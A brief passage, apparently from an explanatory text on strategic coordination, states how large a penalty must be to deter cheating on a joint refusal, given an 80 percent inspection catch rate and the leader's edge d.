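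A joint refusal is easiest to keep when the leader's edge is small. If inspectors catch 80 percent of cheats, a penalty of about 3 percent of the prize is enough to deter cheating at *d* = 0.5, but at *d* = 5 the penalty has to be more than 12 percent.
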